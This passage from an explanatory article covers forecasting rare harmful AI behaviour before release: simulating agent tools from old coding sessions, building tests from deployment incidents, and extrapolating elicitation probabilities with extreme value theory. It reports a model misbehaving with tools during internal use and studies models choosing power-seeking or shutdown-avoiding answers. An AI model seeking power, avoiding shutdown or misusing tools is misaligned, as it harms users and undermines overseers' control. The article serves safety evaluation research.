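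Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

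These aids all depend on records of the tools in use, so they offer much less help with a tool that nobody has used. Old conversations also lack the requests that people would make only once the tool existed. For example, a developer who adds a payment tool to an assistant could replay many old conversations without finding one in which a user asks it to pay a bill. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances".

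Incidents can supply cases that tests lack. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and building tests from the failures. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. This suggests that tests can forecast real behavior well when they closely resemble it, but OpenAI could write these tests only because the model had already misbehaved with the tools it had.

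### Actions too rare to appear in a test

Some actions matter even if they happen once in a million uses. If the chance is one in a million per use, the chance of at least one occurrence in a million independent uses is:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A test of 1,000 uses has only a 0.1% chance of finding an action that occurs on average once in a million uses. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million uses without an occurrence.

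Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A query that produced a harmless response might still have had, say, a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it shows how close the model came to misbehaving even when it did nothing wrong. Their method works as follows:

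1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$. This means either calculating the probability the model gives to a particular harmful response, or sampling many responses and counting the harmful ones.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
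4. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow a line of this kind once the sample is large enough. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, the line implies:

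$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third at each step:

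| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this example, 1,000 test queries would probably produce no harmful responses, but the forecast is that a few queries in a larger deployment will be quite dangerous. The developer can also combine the probabilities for all the expected queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful response, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

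Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

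They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would give a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The model answered only in text, so even accurate forecasts of its answers might not predict its tool calls.

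The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, since the fitted line only describes how risk increases among queries like those in the test. Suppose a new payment tool leads one user in 1,000 to make a kind of request missing from the test, and the model misuses the tool in 10% of those cases. Among a million users, the model would misuse the tool about 100 times, even if the line fitted the old queries perfectly. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put more capable models to new uses. Their largest direct comparison also covered only about 100,000 queries, while companies' models receive billions a day.

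Replaying old conversations has the same limitation. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this, but note that even this would fail if the old conversations don't lead the model to use its new affordances.

Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method while a model is in use. A developer could give a new tool to a few thousand people, measure the elicitation probabilities of their actual requests, and extrapolate from those before giving the tool to everyone. The forecast would be based on requests made with the tool available, but only by the people who had it. If those first users were careful professionals, the forecast could be too low for everyone else, just as the vetted employees' 2% was too low for the whole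 office.
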